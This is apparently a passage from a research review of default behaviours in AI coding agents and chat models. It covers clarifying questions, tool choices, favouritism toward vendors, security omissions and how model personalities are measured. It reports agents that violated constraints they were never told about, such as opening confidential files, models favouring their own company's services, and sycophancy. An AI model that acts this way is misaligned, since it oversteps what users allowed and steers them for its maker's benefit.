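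Vijayvargiya and colleagues also tested the agents in a version where they had to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the success rate it had with full issues, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. Llama tended to ask general questions such as "Are there any existing workarounds?" Qwen 3 Coder had never asked when asking was optional, but now it asked the most questions, about six per issue, and obtained the most information. It was therefore able to ask, but did not do so by default.

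Claude Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much from about four questions, because it searched the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Training can reduce the number of questions further. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask relevant questions that users can answer matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

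### When a question is worth its cost

Whether a model should ask depends on four quantities. Let p be the probability that its guess is wrong, W the cost of a wrong guess, A the cost of asking, and r the probability that the question gets the missing information. Guessing has an expected cost of p × W. Asking costs A, plus the risk that the question fails and the model has to guess anyway, which is (1 − r) × p × W. Asking is therefore cheaper when

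A < r × p × W

Suppose a question takes two minutes of the user's time, a wrong guess wastes 30 minutes, and the guess is wrong 10% of the time. A question that always works saves three minutes on average, so the model should ask. If the question is vague and works only half the time, it saves a minute and a half, which is less than the two minutes it takes, and the model should guess instead. Two models could therefore behave differently and both be right, if one asks better questions or makes better guesses.

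Asking has drawbacks beyond the time it takes to reply. *LHAW* lists the interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and the loss of trust when an agent asks too much. Its experiments suggest that models adjust somewhat for these drawbacks if the prompt mentions them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when the prompt described a user waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive. The extra questions increased the gain in partial progress from 16.7 points to 25.6.

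Judging p is harder for a model. If ten samples agree, p may look close to zero, but all ten can be wrong, as semantic collapse shows. An easy precaution is to state the assumption so that the user can correct it before it causes much harm. This lowers W without interrupting the user. Unfortunately, the models in *Wrong with Confidence* rarely did it.

The rule also favours asking when a mistake would be serious, even if unlikely. If an action would take ten hours to undo, a 1% risk of a mistake means an expected loss of six minutes, which justifies a two-minute question. But agents seem to ask least about the gaps where serious mistakes are likely. In *AM-Bench*, they asked in 31.8% of runs with a missing goal but only 4.9% of runs with a missing constraint, such as a ban on opening confidential files. Every agent that finished a task with a missing constraint violated that constraint.

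This is partly understandable, because an agent can keep working without knowing about a constraint, but not without a goal. Better answers wouldn't help much with missing constraints, because the agents so rarely asked about them. *AM-Bench* estimates that if every question had got a full answer, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, but only from zero to 3.2% for missing constraints. A user who cares about a constraint is better off stating it in the prompt than waiting for the agent to ask.

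## What coding agents choose when no tool is named

Software is a good place to compare defaults because a coding agent's choices are easy to count. If a user types "add a database" and the agent installs PostgreSQL, the choice is visible in the project's files and can be scored without a list of values. Such requests are also ordinary underspecified prompts, unlike the forced dilemmas in many tests of values.

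Most of the evidence comes from one research firm, Amplifying (2026). It sells developer-tool companies data on how often coding agents choose their products, so it benefits if these choices seem important and differ between agents. But it also publishes enough detail to check some of its claims.

### Claude Code's usual picks

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, ran Anthropic's coding agent on four small new projects: a Next.js web app, a Python data service, a browser-only React app, and a command-line tool. They used five prompts for each of 20 tool categories, such as databases and payments, and no prompt named a tool. Three Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) answered each prompt three times in every project where it applied, giving 2,430 responses.

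Claude Code strongly favoured one tool in some categories. Among responses with a clear pick, it chose GitHub Actions 94% of the time for running automatic checks whenever the code changes, and Stripe 91% of the time for payments. Other categories had no clear favourite. For features that update live, such as chat, the most common pick was custom code, which the agent writes itself instead of using an existing tool, but this made up only 21% of picks. Across all categories, custom code accounted for 252 of 2,073 picks, or 12%.

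The other 357 responses contained no clear pick. In 136 of these (38%), Claude Code asked a question, such as how many background jobs the user expected. That is less than 6% of all responses, so it usually made a choice without asking.

The project affected the picks more than anything else Ong and Vikati varied. The table shows the most common pick in three of the projects.

| Category | Next.js app | Python service | React app |
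|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Vercel (100%) | Railway (82%) | Vercel (100%) |
| Database | PostgreSQL (90%) | PostgreSQL (77%) | Supabase (70%) |
| User login | NextAuth.js (91%) | Custom code (100%) | Custom code (44%) |
| Testing | Vitest (61%) | pytest (100%) | Vitest (80%) |

Much of this is sensible adaptation. Vitest is a JavaScript tool, for example, so it would be useless for a Python service.

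Claude Code's defaults were fairly stable across rewordings and runs. On average, 76% of the prompts in a category led to the same top tool. When a model answered the same prompt three times, all three picks matched for 73% of prompts. For package managers, which install other people's code, the picks varied more with the wording than between runs. All three runs matched for 93% of prompts, but only three of the five wordings led to the usual pick, pnpm. In both web projects, each of the three models picked pnpm in exactly 60% of its responses, which is what you'd expect if three wordings always led to pnpm and two never did.

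Stability across versions is harder to judge. Ong and Vikati report that the three models shared a top pick in 18 of 20 categories, but their project-by-project tables show agreement in only 38 of 54 comparisons, or 70%. The largest change was in libraries that connect a JavaScript program to its database. Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma 79% of the time, while Opus 4.6 always picked the newer Drizzle. That result is based on at most 15 responses per model.

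Separate copies of Claude Code also scored the responses, reading each one and recording the pick. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of these records and found about 85% accurate. Errors at that rate would hardly affect GitHub Actions' lead, but they could change the winner in a category where the top answer has 21%.

We can't judge from the counts whether a pick is good. GitHub Actions may be the top pick because it suits these projects or because it appears so often in the text models learn from. Even a well-known tool may not be picked, though. Claude Code mentioned Redux, which manages a web app's data, 23 times but never made it the main pick.

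### The same prompts for Codex

In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) gave 60 new prompts to Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and to OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.3. The prompts covered 12 categories and five projects. People reviewed all 1,470 responses and corrected 224 of the picks that a simple program had recorded.

The two agents had the same most common answer in 7 of the 12 categories. In six of these it was custom code, and in the seventh it was Grafana, a tool for searching logs. The agents agree less than this suggests, because two agents that both write custom code may write quite different things. The scoring rule also counted a response as custom code whenever the agent wrote a working feature, whatever tools it mentioned, so some of the agreement shows only that both agents often start building when asked.

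Pooling the projects hides further differences. Across all five projects combined, both agents most often wrote custom code to store passwords and keys, but their top picks matched in only one project. Their top picks for controlling what each user may do matched in all five. Both usually wrote their own code in four projects and used a library called Pundit in the fifth, which was built with the Rails framework.

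Some of the disagreements are also smaller than they look. One user asked whether there was a faster way to run a Next.js project than Node.js, the standard program for running JavaScript. Ong recorded Codex's pick as Node.js and Claude Code's as Bun, a newer alternative. But Codex suggested trying Bun to install packages, and Claude Code noted that the site would still run on Node.js, so their advice was nearly the same. In another example, Ong recorded Codex's pick for storing keys as Infisical and Claude Code's as HashiCorp Vault, although Claude Code had recommended starting with Infisical or Doppler.

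As with clarifying questions, a gap between Claude Code and Codex may come from the harness (the software around the model) rather than the model. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study of both agents, cites evidence that the libraries Claude Code recommended changed when a release brought a new model, but not when only the harness changed. That points towards the model, but the plan takes no position on how much each contributes.

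### Do agents favour their own company's tools?

Two of Ong's categories tested this directly. OpenAI had bought Statsig, a service for feature flags, which let a company turn a feature on for only some users, and Anthropic had bought Bun. Codex recommended Statsig in 20 of 75 responses (27%), while Claude Code mentioned it 21 times but never recommended it. Claude Code recommended Bun in 19 of 30 responses (63%) and Codex in 4 (13%).

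These gaps are only thin evidence of favouritism. The 30 responses about Bun come from five prompts, each run three times in each of two projects, so they cover only ten distinct questions. There were also large gaps for tools that neither company owned. For text messages and phone notifications, Claude Code chose Twilio 59% of the time, while Codex chose it 25% of the time. Ong doesn't claim to know the cause.

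A second comparison found almost no gap between the agents. On 19 March 2026, OpenAI announced plans to buy Astral, which makes two Python tools, Ruff for checking and formatting code and uv for installing packages. *The Tools OpenAI Agreed to Buy* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) collected 630 responses from the same two agents about Python tools. Ruff made up 49% of Claude Code's picks and 45% of Codex's, and uv made up 28% of each. For managing packages, Anthropic's Claude Code chose uv more often than OpenAI's Codex did, in all 45 responses compared with 37 of 43.

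This doesn't rule out favouritism. GPT-5.3 was already in use before the announcement, so OpenAI had little chance to train it to favour a company it was about to buy. Several prompts also asked for the "best" or "fastest" tool, which Ong and Vikati think favours Ruff and uv. The more modest conclusion is that rival agents can agree almost completely where one tool has become standard. For checking data types in Python, where two tools compete, Claude Code chose mypy 80% of the time, while Codex split almost evenly between mypy and Pyright.

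Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested favouritism with a better design. They gave 13 models programming tasks in 20 scenarios that required an outside service, such as file storage or translation, where several companies offer comparable ones. Ten models came from companies with ties to some of these services, including Google and Amazon. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, had no such ties, so they served as a baseline:

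bias = share of picks going to the model's own company − share of the baseline models' picks going to that company

Suppose a Google model picks Google's services 50% of the time and the baseline models pick them 35% of the time. The bias is then 15 percentage points, because Google's services would probably get 35% of the picks anyway.

Six of the ten models showed a significant bias towards their own company when they only wrote code, with the largest at 18.8 points. When models worked as agents and built a ten-file project, the largest bias was 39.2 points. Early choices also tended to carry over to later files. In the strongest case, after an agent chose its own company's service for the first file, that company's services made up 90.3% of its choices in later files with unrelated tasks.

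This is good evidence for one kind of vendor-specific default, although it doesn't show that any company intended it. The test included no Claude models, so it can't explain the Bun result. Catal and colleagues also counted OpenAI's models as tied to Microsoft's cloud services, a looser connection than the one between Google's models and Google's own cloud services.

Favouritism isn't universal either. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, asked three agents which company's language model an app should use. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5, recommended Anthropic in all 60 responses. In English, the agents from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai never recommended their own makers, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 most often recommended Anthropic. (The same report misquotes Codex's earlier rate for Bun as 2%.)

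Hidden instructions in the product, which Ong and Vikati couldn't see, may explain part of Claude Code's perfect record. Similarly, Amplifying (2026) found that OpenAI's personal agent, Dots, defaults to OpenAI's own platform when it builds apps, but this may reflect the publishing tools OpenAI gave it more than any tendency of the model.

### The same questions in Chinese

Ong and Vikati designed the study of Kimi, GLM and Claude mainly to compare languages. They asked 60 questions in English and then in Chinese, in 12 categories where a Chinese company offers a serious alternative to the usual Western tool. Companies that mainly serve mainland China got less than 2% of each agent's picks in English, but 20% to 31% in Chinese.

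Some of the change between languages is ordinary variation between runs, so the table shows both. Each figure is the share of cases in which the agent's top pick changed.

| Agent's model | Between two runs | Between English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21% | 30% |
| Kimi K3 | 30% | 47% |
| GLM-5.2 | 35% | 61% |

Switching language therefore made little difference to Claude beyond the usual variation, and a large difference to GLM.

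This kind of change may be reasonable, because a question in Chinese suggests that the app's users may be in China, where some Western services don't work. Google's notification service, for example, doesn't reach Chinese Android phones. The agents also usually kept the Western tool in their answer. Kimi and GLM gave separate recommendations for China and for other countries in about 58% of their Chinese answers, and Claude did so in 28%.

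In the English results, any two of the three agents picked the same top tool for 59% to 63% of prompts. GLM matched its own pick in another run only 65% of the time, though that figure apparently covers both languages. So a user who switched from GLM to Kimi might see little more change than one who asked GLM twice.

### Smaller choices inside the code

Users rarely have an opinion on the smaller decisions in a program, such as whether it should return an ID as a number or as text. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, tested six such decisions with two Claude models and two GPT models, including the recent GPT-6 Sol. Each decision had two options that passed the same tests. When the project contained no relevant examples, all four models favoured the same option for each decision.

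Zhu and colleagues then filled the project with code that used the opposite option. The agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 trials, which is less surprising given that the prompt told them to follow the project's conventions. They still had to decide which code counted as a convention. They adopted the alternative option 96% of the time when three files in the part of the project they were extending used it, but only 4% of the time when the three files were in a neighbouring part.

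These defaults are identical across two vendors, which fits the view that rival models mostly make the same choices. But a few nearby files are enough to override them, so a test on an empty project reveals little about what an agent will do in an old one. In established projects, the larger choices have often already been made, too. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) looked at code changes that agents had proposed in real projects and found that the packages they newly added were mostly for testing and other development work.

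Older models also made very similar choices when they worked without a project or an agent's tools. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 Python tasks and told them to use an outside library without naming one. Every model used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib more than any other library. Models often used NumPy unnecessarily, and it appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't need it.

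The models differed more on some open-ended projects, and models from the same vendor did not always make similar choices. For a deep learning project, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet always used PyTorch, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku used TensorFlow in 75% of its responses and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini used TensorFlow in 97%.

Twist and colleagues also asked each model which programming language was best for five projects where speed mattered, then had it write the code. The model's top recommendation matched the language it mostly used in only 7 of 40 cases, so stated opinions were a poor guide to behavior, as they were with the rankings of values. Python was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 cases, even though the models didn't rate it highly for these projects and sometimes left it out of their recommendations.

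### Safeguards the user didn't request

Someone who asks for a login page probably wants it to be secure but may not know which protections to request. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code (running Opus 4.6) and Codex (running GPT-5.4) build the same app. Each session used six prompts in sequence, covering login, file uploads, search, an admin area, messages from an outside service and preparation for public use. Each agent built the app three times with FastAPI, a framework for Python services, and three times with Next.js, for a total of 12 sessions.

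The prompts stated some safeguards, such as a list of permitted file types and a ban on exposing error details, but not others, such as how to protect stored passwords. Ong and Vikati ran 33 attacks and checks on each finished app, 25 for the stated requirements and eight for protections that the prompts hadn't mentioned. The table shows how many of each agent's six apps had the unmentioned protections.

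| Protection | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't reveal whether an email address has an account | 6 | 6 |
| Blocks file names designed to reach other folders | 6 | 6 |
| Handles negative page numbers safely | 6 | 6 |
| Rejects a one-character password | 2 | 1 |
| Slows down repeated failed logins | 0 | 0 |
| Sends three standard security instructions to the browser (one test each) | 0 | 0 |

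The agents are almost indistinguishable here. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that many companies limit login attempts with a separate service in front of the app, so not every omission is a mistake. But nine of the 12 apps accept the password "a", which is hard to defend.

To protect stored passwords, Claude Code installed a package called bcrypt in all six sessions, while Codex always used the programming language's built-in functions. Both methods are acceptable. For login tokens, which prove that a user has signed in, Claude Code always used a library, while Codex wrote its own code in two sessions. One of Codex's versions compared signatures in a way that could in theory help an attacker.

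The framework affected scores on the stated requirements far more than the agent did. With FastAPI, Claude Code passed 96% of the tests and Codex 92%. With Next.js, Claude Code averaged 73% and Codex 75%, and both agents' scores varied widely between sessions. Across the 12 scores, the choice of framework accounts for 51% of the variance and the choice of agent for about 0.2%. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the framework gap to six tests that FastAPI's built-in features make easier to pass. They attribute Codex's lower FastAPI score to its password method, but also write that this method passes the test, so the gap between the agents with FastAPI may be a scoring error.

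Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a similar test by DryRun Security, which makes a code scanner and so has an interest in finding problems. Claude Code, Codex and a Gemini model each built two apps without security instructions. DryRun found at least one vulnerability in 26 of the agents' 30 batches of changes. All three agents left sensitive functions open to people who shouldn't have access. They also wrote code to limit repeated requests but never connected it to the app. Codex finished with the fewest problems in both apps, though two apps are too few to rank the agents.

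### Is "builds rather than buys" a priority?

Ong and Vikati summarised their February results as "agents build, not buy", but in July, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* described the same results as showing "a model that buys". Both descriptions refer to the same 12% share for custom code. If the first is right, Claude Code may have an implicit priority, such as independence from outside companies. Custom code was the most common single label, but it covered 12 categories, whereas GitHub Actions could be chosen in only one.

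Newer Claude models choose custom code more often. On the February prompts, it made up 21.4% of picks for Fable 5 and 20.5% for Opus 4.8, compared with 11% to 14% for the three earlier models. For caching (keeping data ready for quick reuse), custom code rose from 0% of picks with Sonnet 4.5 to 57% with Fable 5, but for email it rose only from 32% to 34%.

Amplifying also found that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed on whether to build or use a tool for 95% of 248 prompts, but on the exact tool for only 80%. It concludes that models of the same generation share the build-or-buy decision but vary more in which brand they choose. Part of this difference arises because two models are more likely to agree by chance when there are only two options. Two models that each built at random 21% of the time would agree on about 67% of prompts. The observed 95% is well above that, so these two models seem to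 share a default.

How often the models default to custom code depends heavily on the questions. Custom code made up about 14% of Opus 4.6's picks on the February prompts and 33% on the March ones, which covered different categories and were scored under the more generous rule. For feature flags, which appeared in both sets, its rate was 78% in February and 41% in March. Wording probably matters, because a model can respond to "add feature flags" by writing code, but a request for the best platform calls for a product. Fable 5 wrote its own feature flags in 71% of its responses, but when the prompt asked which service to use, it picked the company PostHog all nine times.

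Sometimes the agent had little choice. Fable 5 built its own login system in one project because the alternative, Supabase, needed an account and keys that only the user could create. In one of Codex's sessions, the restricted environment blocked access to the site that supplies JavaScript packages. Many of the custom builds were also meant to be temporary. For a third of its custom builds, Fable 5 named a product that could replace them later, and it named Redis for all 16 of its custom caches.

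A general priority for building should also affect how an agent handles passwords and login tokens. In the security study, Claude Code consistently installed packages for these, while Codex relied more on its own code. Yet in the March comparison, Claude Code had the slightly higher rate of custom code, 33% to Codex's 28%. "Builds rather than buys" therefore seems to summarise a list of categories better than it describes a priority. A more plausible priority would be finishing the job without needing anything from the user. Researchers could test this by repeating the prompts with the accounts and keys already in place and checking whether the agents still wrote their own login systems.

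## Can the differences between models be measured and named?

"Builds rather than buys" was a poor label because it described the mix of questions as much as the agents. Most short descriptions of a model risk the same mistake. To check one, we need to know whether the models can be told apart, whether the description captures how they differ, and whether the difference is large enough to matter. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't guarantee the others. A program may recognise a model's writing almost every time without helping anyone describe it, and a difference that is easy to name may be too small for a user to notice.

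### Telling models apart

A trained program can tell rival models apart. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 responses from each model and used 10,000 from each to train a classifier, a program that reads a response and guesses which model wrote it. The classifier was right on 97.1% of the remaining responses, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

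Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Accuracy was 59.8% for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, compared with 96.3% for four small models from different vendors. Random guessing would score 25% in both cases, so the comparison is fair, and it supports the view that a vendor's models share defaults. But the four Qwen models belong to one generation and differ mainly in size. Telling GPT-4o from a GPT model released a year later would be a better test of whether a vendor's style lasts.

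Even when a prompt specified length or formatting, which most prompts leave open, the classifier could usually identify the model from its other choices. When Sun and colleagues told the four small models to write a single paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy fell only to 93.0%. Asking for plain text without lists or bold type lowered it to 91.4%. The differences were also fairly stable across kinds of prompt. A classifier trained on responses to one collection of prompts was right at least 88.3% of the time on responses to three other collections.

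Much of what distinguishes the models is their vocabulary. When Sun and colleagues removed the punctuation and shuffled the words in the five larger models' responses, accuracy in identifying the model was still 88.9%. GPT-4o favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Layout also distinguishes the models. When they replaced all the text with "xxx" and kept only the headings, lists and other formatting, accuracy was 73.1%.

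It is less clear how much the models differ in what they include. Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses, which should remove most of the original wording. Accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after a one-paragraph summary. They conclude that the models differ in meaning as well as style. That is probably right, but a summary can keep some of the original's phrasing and level of detail, so the 58.1% may overstate the differences in content.

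### Why easy to identify doesn't mean very different

These results are compatible with Jiang and colleagues' finding that rival models give similar answers to open-ended prompts, because a classifier can combine many weak clues. Suppose two models' writing differs on 400 independent features, by only 0.2 standard deviations each. A guess based on one feature would be right 54% of the time. Adding up all 400 features multiplies the gap between the models by 400 but the spread only by √400, or 20. The models are then 0.2 × 20 = 4 standard deviations apart on the total, and a guess based on the total would be right about 98% of the time. Real features overlap, so a classifier would need more than 400 to reach that accuracy, but a long response contains plenty.

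In another experiment, Sun and colleagues left Grok-2 out of a classifier's training data, then made the classifier attribute each Grok-2 response to one of five other models. It chose GPT-4o for 82.8% of them, so Grok-2 wrote more like GPT-4o than like the other four. But a classifier trained on responses from both models could still tell them apart 97.7% of the time.

### From 3,307 values to four axes

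Sun and colleagues also tried to describe the differences by having a judge model compare pairs of responses and then summarise its comparisons. It described GPT-4o as detailed and engaging, with elaborate formatting, and Claude as concise and direct. These descriptions are easy to understand, but readers can't tell from them how often they hold or how much the two models differ.

Anthropic has tried to quantify descriptions like these, though only for its own models. The work began with *Values in the Wild*, the source of the 3,307 values that Zhang and colleagues used. In it, Huang and colleagues counted any consideration about what is good or right as a value if it appeared to influence a response to a subjective question. Anthropic reports that their 700,000 conversations all date from one week of February 2025. The most common values included helpfulness, professionalism and transparency.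 Human reviewers found that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. That is reassuring, but agreeing that "transparency" fits a conversation is easier than coming up with the same label independently.

A list of 3,307 values is too long for comparing models, so Anthropic's July 2026 study, *Claude's values across models and languages*, grouped the list by hand into 339 broader values. It sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a new job or a conflict with a friend. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages. For each conversation, Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent.

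Some values tend to appear together. Responses that Claude marked as warm were often also marked as encouraging and positive, and less often as rigorous and accurate. Anthropic used dimensionality reduction, a statistical technique that finds such groupings, to condense the 339 values into four axes. The table lists some of the values that contribute most to each end of each axis.

| Axis | First end | Second end |
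|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | Accommodation, adaptability, respect for preferences | Responsibility, responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | Positive framing, warmth, encouragement | Rigor, accuracy, transparency |
| Depth vs. Brevity | Nuance, user empowerment, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance, accommodation |
| Candor vs. Execution | Intellectual honesty, humility, transparency | Results orientation, optimization, order |

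In a simplified example, warmth counts +2 on the Warmth vs. Rigor axis, encouragement +1, accuracy −2 and rigor −1. A conversation with warmth and encouragement scores +3, and one with accuracy and rigor scores −3. A conversation with all four values scores 0, but so does one with none of them, so a middle score can mean that both sides of the axis are present or that neither is. This matters most for the last two axes in the table. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, depth could appear with brevity in the same conversation, and candor with execution.

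The names of the axes can also be misread. Accommodation is among the strongest contributors to both deference and brevity, and transparency to both rigor and candor. "Brevity" here covers both length and doing only what the user asked.

Users bring different problems to different models, which could make the models look different when they aren't. Someone writing about a bereavement, for example, will probably get a warm reply from any model. Anthropic therefore controlled for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed. This makes the comparison much fairer, but users chose their own models, so those who talk to Opus 4.7 may still differ from the rest in ways the controls miss. Controlling for the user's values could also hide a real difference. If a warm model makes its users write more warmly, the adjustment removes some of the warmth the model caused.

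The four axes capture about 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after these controls. This figure measures how much detail is kept when 339 values are reduced to four axes, not how much of the variation is due to the model. The axes could still capture 15% if all three models had identical averages, because individual conversations would still differ in warmth or caution.

### Three Claude models

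Anthropic gives each model's average position in standard deviations from the average of all conversations. These are the positions on the two axes where the models differ most clearly:

| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | 0.14 towards deference | 0.09 towards deference | 0.24 towards caution |
| Depth vs. Brevity | 0.14 towards brevity | 0.08 towards brevity | 0.23 towards depth |

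Sonnet 4.6 more often affirmed the user's ideas, joked and offered comfort. Opus 4.6 tended to get straight to the point and do only what was asked. Opus 4.7 more often warned of risks without being asked, challenged false assumptions and criticised the user's work. People who ask for comments on a business plan seldom say how blunt the comments should be, so these defaults affect the comments they get.

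The differences between models are not very stable across versions. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are 0.33 standard deviations apart on Deference vs. Caution, whereas Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 are only 0.05 apart. This counts against the idea that "Claude" has one level of caution.

The results for warmth are harder to interpret. Sonnet 4.6 is 0.17 towards warmth and Opus 4.6 is 0.10 towards rigor. Because the sample has equal numbers from each model, the three positions should average about zero, which would put Opus 4.7 about 0.07 towards rigor. But Anthropic says Opus 4.7 leans most towards rigor. Either the averaging is more complicated than it appears or Anthropic is wrong about which Opus model leans further towards rigor.

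The profiles match earlier descriptions of the models. Users had commented that Opus 4.7 hedges a lot, and Anthropic had called Sonnet 4.6 warm when it released the model. Anthropic takes the match as a sign that the method measures something real. But as The Decoder points out, the profiles largely match Anthropic's own descriptions of its models, so this isn't an independent check. The evidence would be more convincing if readers described the same differences without knowing which model they were reading.

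### The same models in 20 languages

Claude's responses leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigor in English and Russian. In Hindi and Arabic, the models used more polite language and humour and more often affirmed the user's ideas. In English and Russian, they more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

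On the other axes, Claude was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English, and it leaned towards candor in Dutch and execution in Indonesian. Languages differed least on Deference vs. Caution and Depth vs. Brevity, the two axes on which Opus 4.7 differs greatly from the other models. Caution therefore seems to vary less across languages than warmth, though it changed considerably between two versions of Opus.

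Some of the language effect may come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which assigned the labels and may label a polite Hindi sentence as warmer than a Russian sentence that does the same job. The Decoder reports that Anthropic tested the labels on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but still doesn't rule out some bias. Even with perfect labels, part of the difference could reflect what counts as normal politeness in each language. A phrase that sounds warm in English may be merely correct in Hindi, so its use there wouldn't show a change in the model's priorities. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the variation is desirable.

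### How large are the differences?

The positions on Deference vs. Caution allow a rough estimate of how much the model matters. They are measured in standard deviations of all conversations, so the total variance is 1. With equal numbers of conversations from each model, the between-model variance is

(0.14² + 0.09² + 0.24²) ÷ 3 = 0.0853 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.028

The choice among these three models therefore explains about 3% of the variance on this axis and 2.6% on Depth vs. Brevity. The rest comes from other differences between conversations, including their language, and from errors in the labels.

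Comparing one conversation from each of two models makes the 3% more concrete. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.38 standard deviations apart on this axis. If each model's conversations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation close to 1, the difference between two random conversations, one from each model, has a standard deviation of about √2, or 1.41. The Opus conversation would be more cautious about 61% of the time. Someone who saw only a single conversation's position on this axis would correctly guess which of the two models produced it about 58% of the time. Adding Depth vs. Brevity would raise that to only about 60%, if the two axes are independent. The classifier did much better on its own set of models because it could use every word.

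Averages are far more reliable. The gap between two averages of 100 conversations has a standard deviation of √(2/100), or 0.14. A difference of 0.38 is about 2.7 times that, so Opus 4.7 would have the more cautious average in over 99% of such comparisons. A company that handles thousands of customer messages would notice a difference that a person with one question probably wouldn't.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 are only 0.05 apart, so averages of 100 conversations from each would put them in the right order just 64% of the time. It would take nearly 6,000 conversations from each model to be as sure as in the previous comparison. Anthropic had over 100,000 from each, enough to detect a difference this small with great confidence. The company describes the differences between models as small relative to the variation across conversations.

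All of these figures depend on the published positions using the same conversations and spread as the calculation, and on conversations being independent. The 61% also depends on the bell curves. The same average gap could arise if Opus 4.7 behaved just like Sonnet 4.6 in 90% of conversations and was 3.8 standard deviations more cautious in the other 10%. A random Opus conversation would then be more cautious than a random Sonnet one only about 55% of the time, but users making the affected requests, such as those about medicine or money, would easily notice the difference.

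Labelling errors probably make the model look less important than it is. If random errors accounted for 30% of the variance on the axis, the 3% explained by the model would be about 4% of the remaining variance.

### Comparisons across vendors

Anthropic's sample contains only Claude, so its figures can't show how far Claude is from GPT or Gemini. AA-PersonalityBench, one test designed for broader comparisons, measures how models communicate rather than whether they are correct. *AI Model Evaluations*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, describes 30 judged personality traits, which the company combines into eight indexes, and 21 measured characteristics of the models' communication.

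Combining traits makes a comparison easier to read but can hide differences. For example, if model C scored 80 for humour and 20 for encouragement, and model D scored 50 for both, an index that averaged the two traits would give both models 50, although users would find C funny and rather cold. The test also uses a private dataset, which makes it hard for vendors to train their models on the questions but prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions suit some models better than others.

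Measuring characteristics that a program can count avoids some disputes about judgement. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which introduces an open-source toolkit for measuring models' personality traits, mentions concerns about an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that wrote long answers full of emojis. Anyone who counts the emojis will get the same result, but two careful readers may disagree about whether an answer is warm.

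Broader comparisons reach different conclusions depending on the traits they cover. *Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) found the personalities of leading models similar enough to suggest that developers have tacitly agreed on what a good assistant is like. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) profiled 18 models and found that the top ones were converging in abstract and causal reasoning but varied widely in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Both could be right, because models might share a polite, helpful manner but differ in how readily they give in when a user is wrong.

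Users can also notice differences between models from the same vendor. Krishna and colleagues recall that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained that the new model was colder and more mechanical. Complaints are a poor measure of how many people noticed, but they show that some differences between one vendor's models matter to users.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, is the largest of these comparisons. They ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and had a judge model score them on 809 measures of behaviour that could help or harm a user. On average, the models showed the desirable behaviours 68.7% of the time and avoided the undesirable ones 53.1% of the time. The gap between the best and worst models was 15.9 percentage points for showing desirable behaviours and 38.6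 points for avoiding undesirable ones.

The 38.6-point spread is not directly comparable with the 3% in the Claude calculation, because it measures the gap between only the two most extreme of ten models. If the ten scores follow a bell curve, that gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12.5 points, or a between-model variance of 0.016. At an average of 53.1%, a single pass-or-fail result has a variance of 0.531 × 0.469, or 0.249. Differences between models would then explain about 6% of the variance in individual results for avoiding harm and, by the same calculation, about 1% for helpful behaviours.

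The rankings also changed with the benchmark, the user's age and the weight given to each measure. A user who cares mainly about privacy and one who cares mainly about learning could therefore reasonably choose different models from the same results.

### Whose judgement and whose labels

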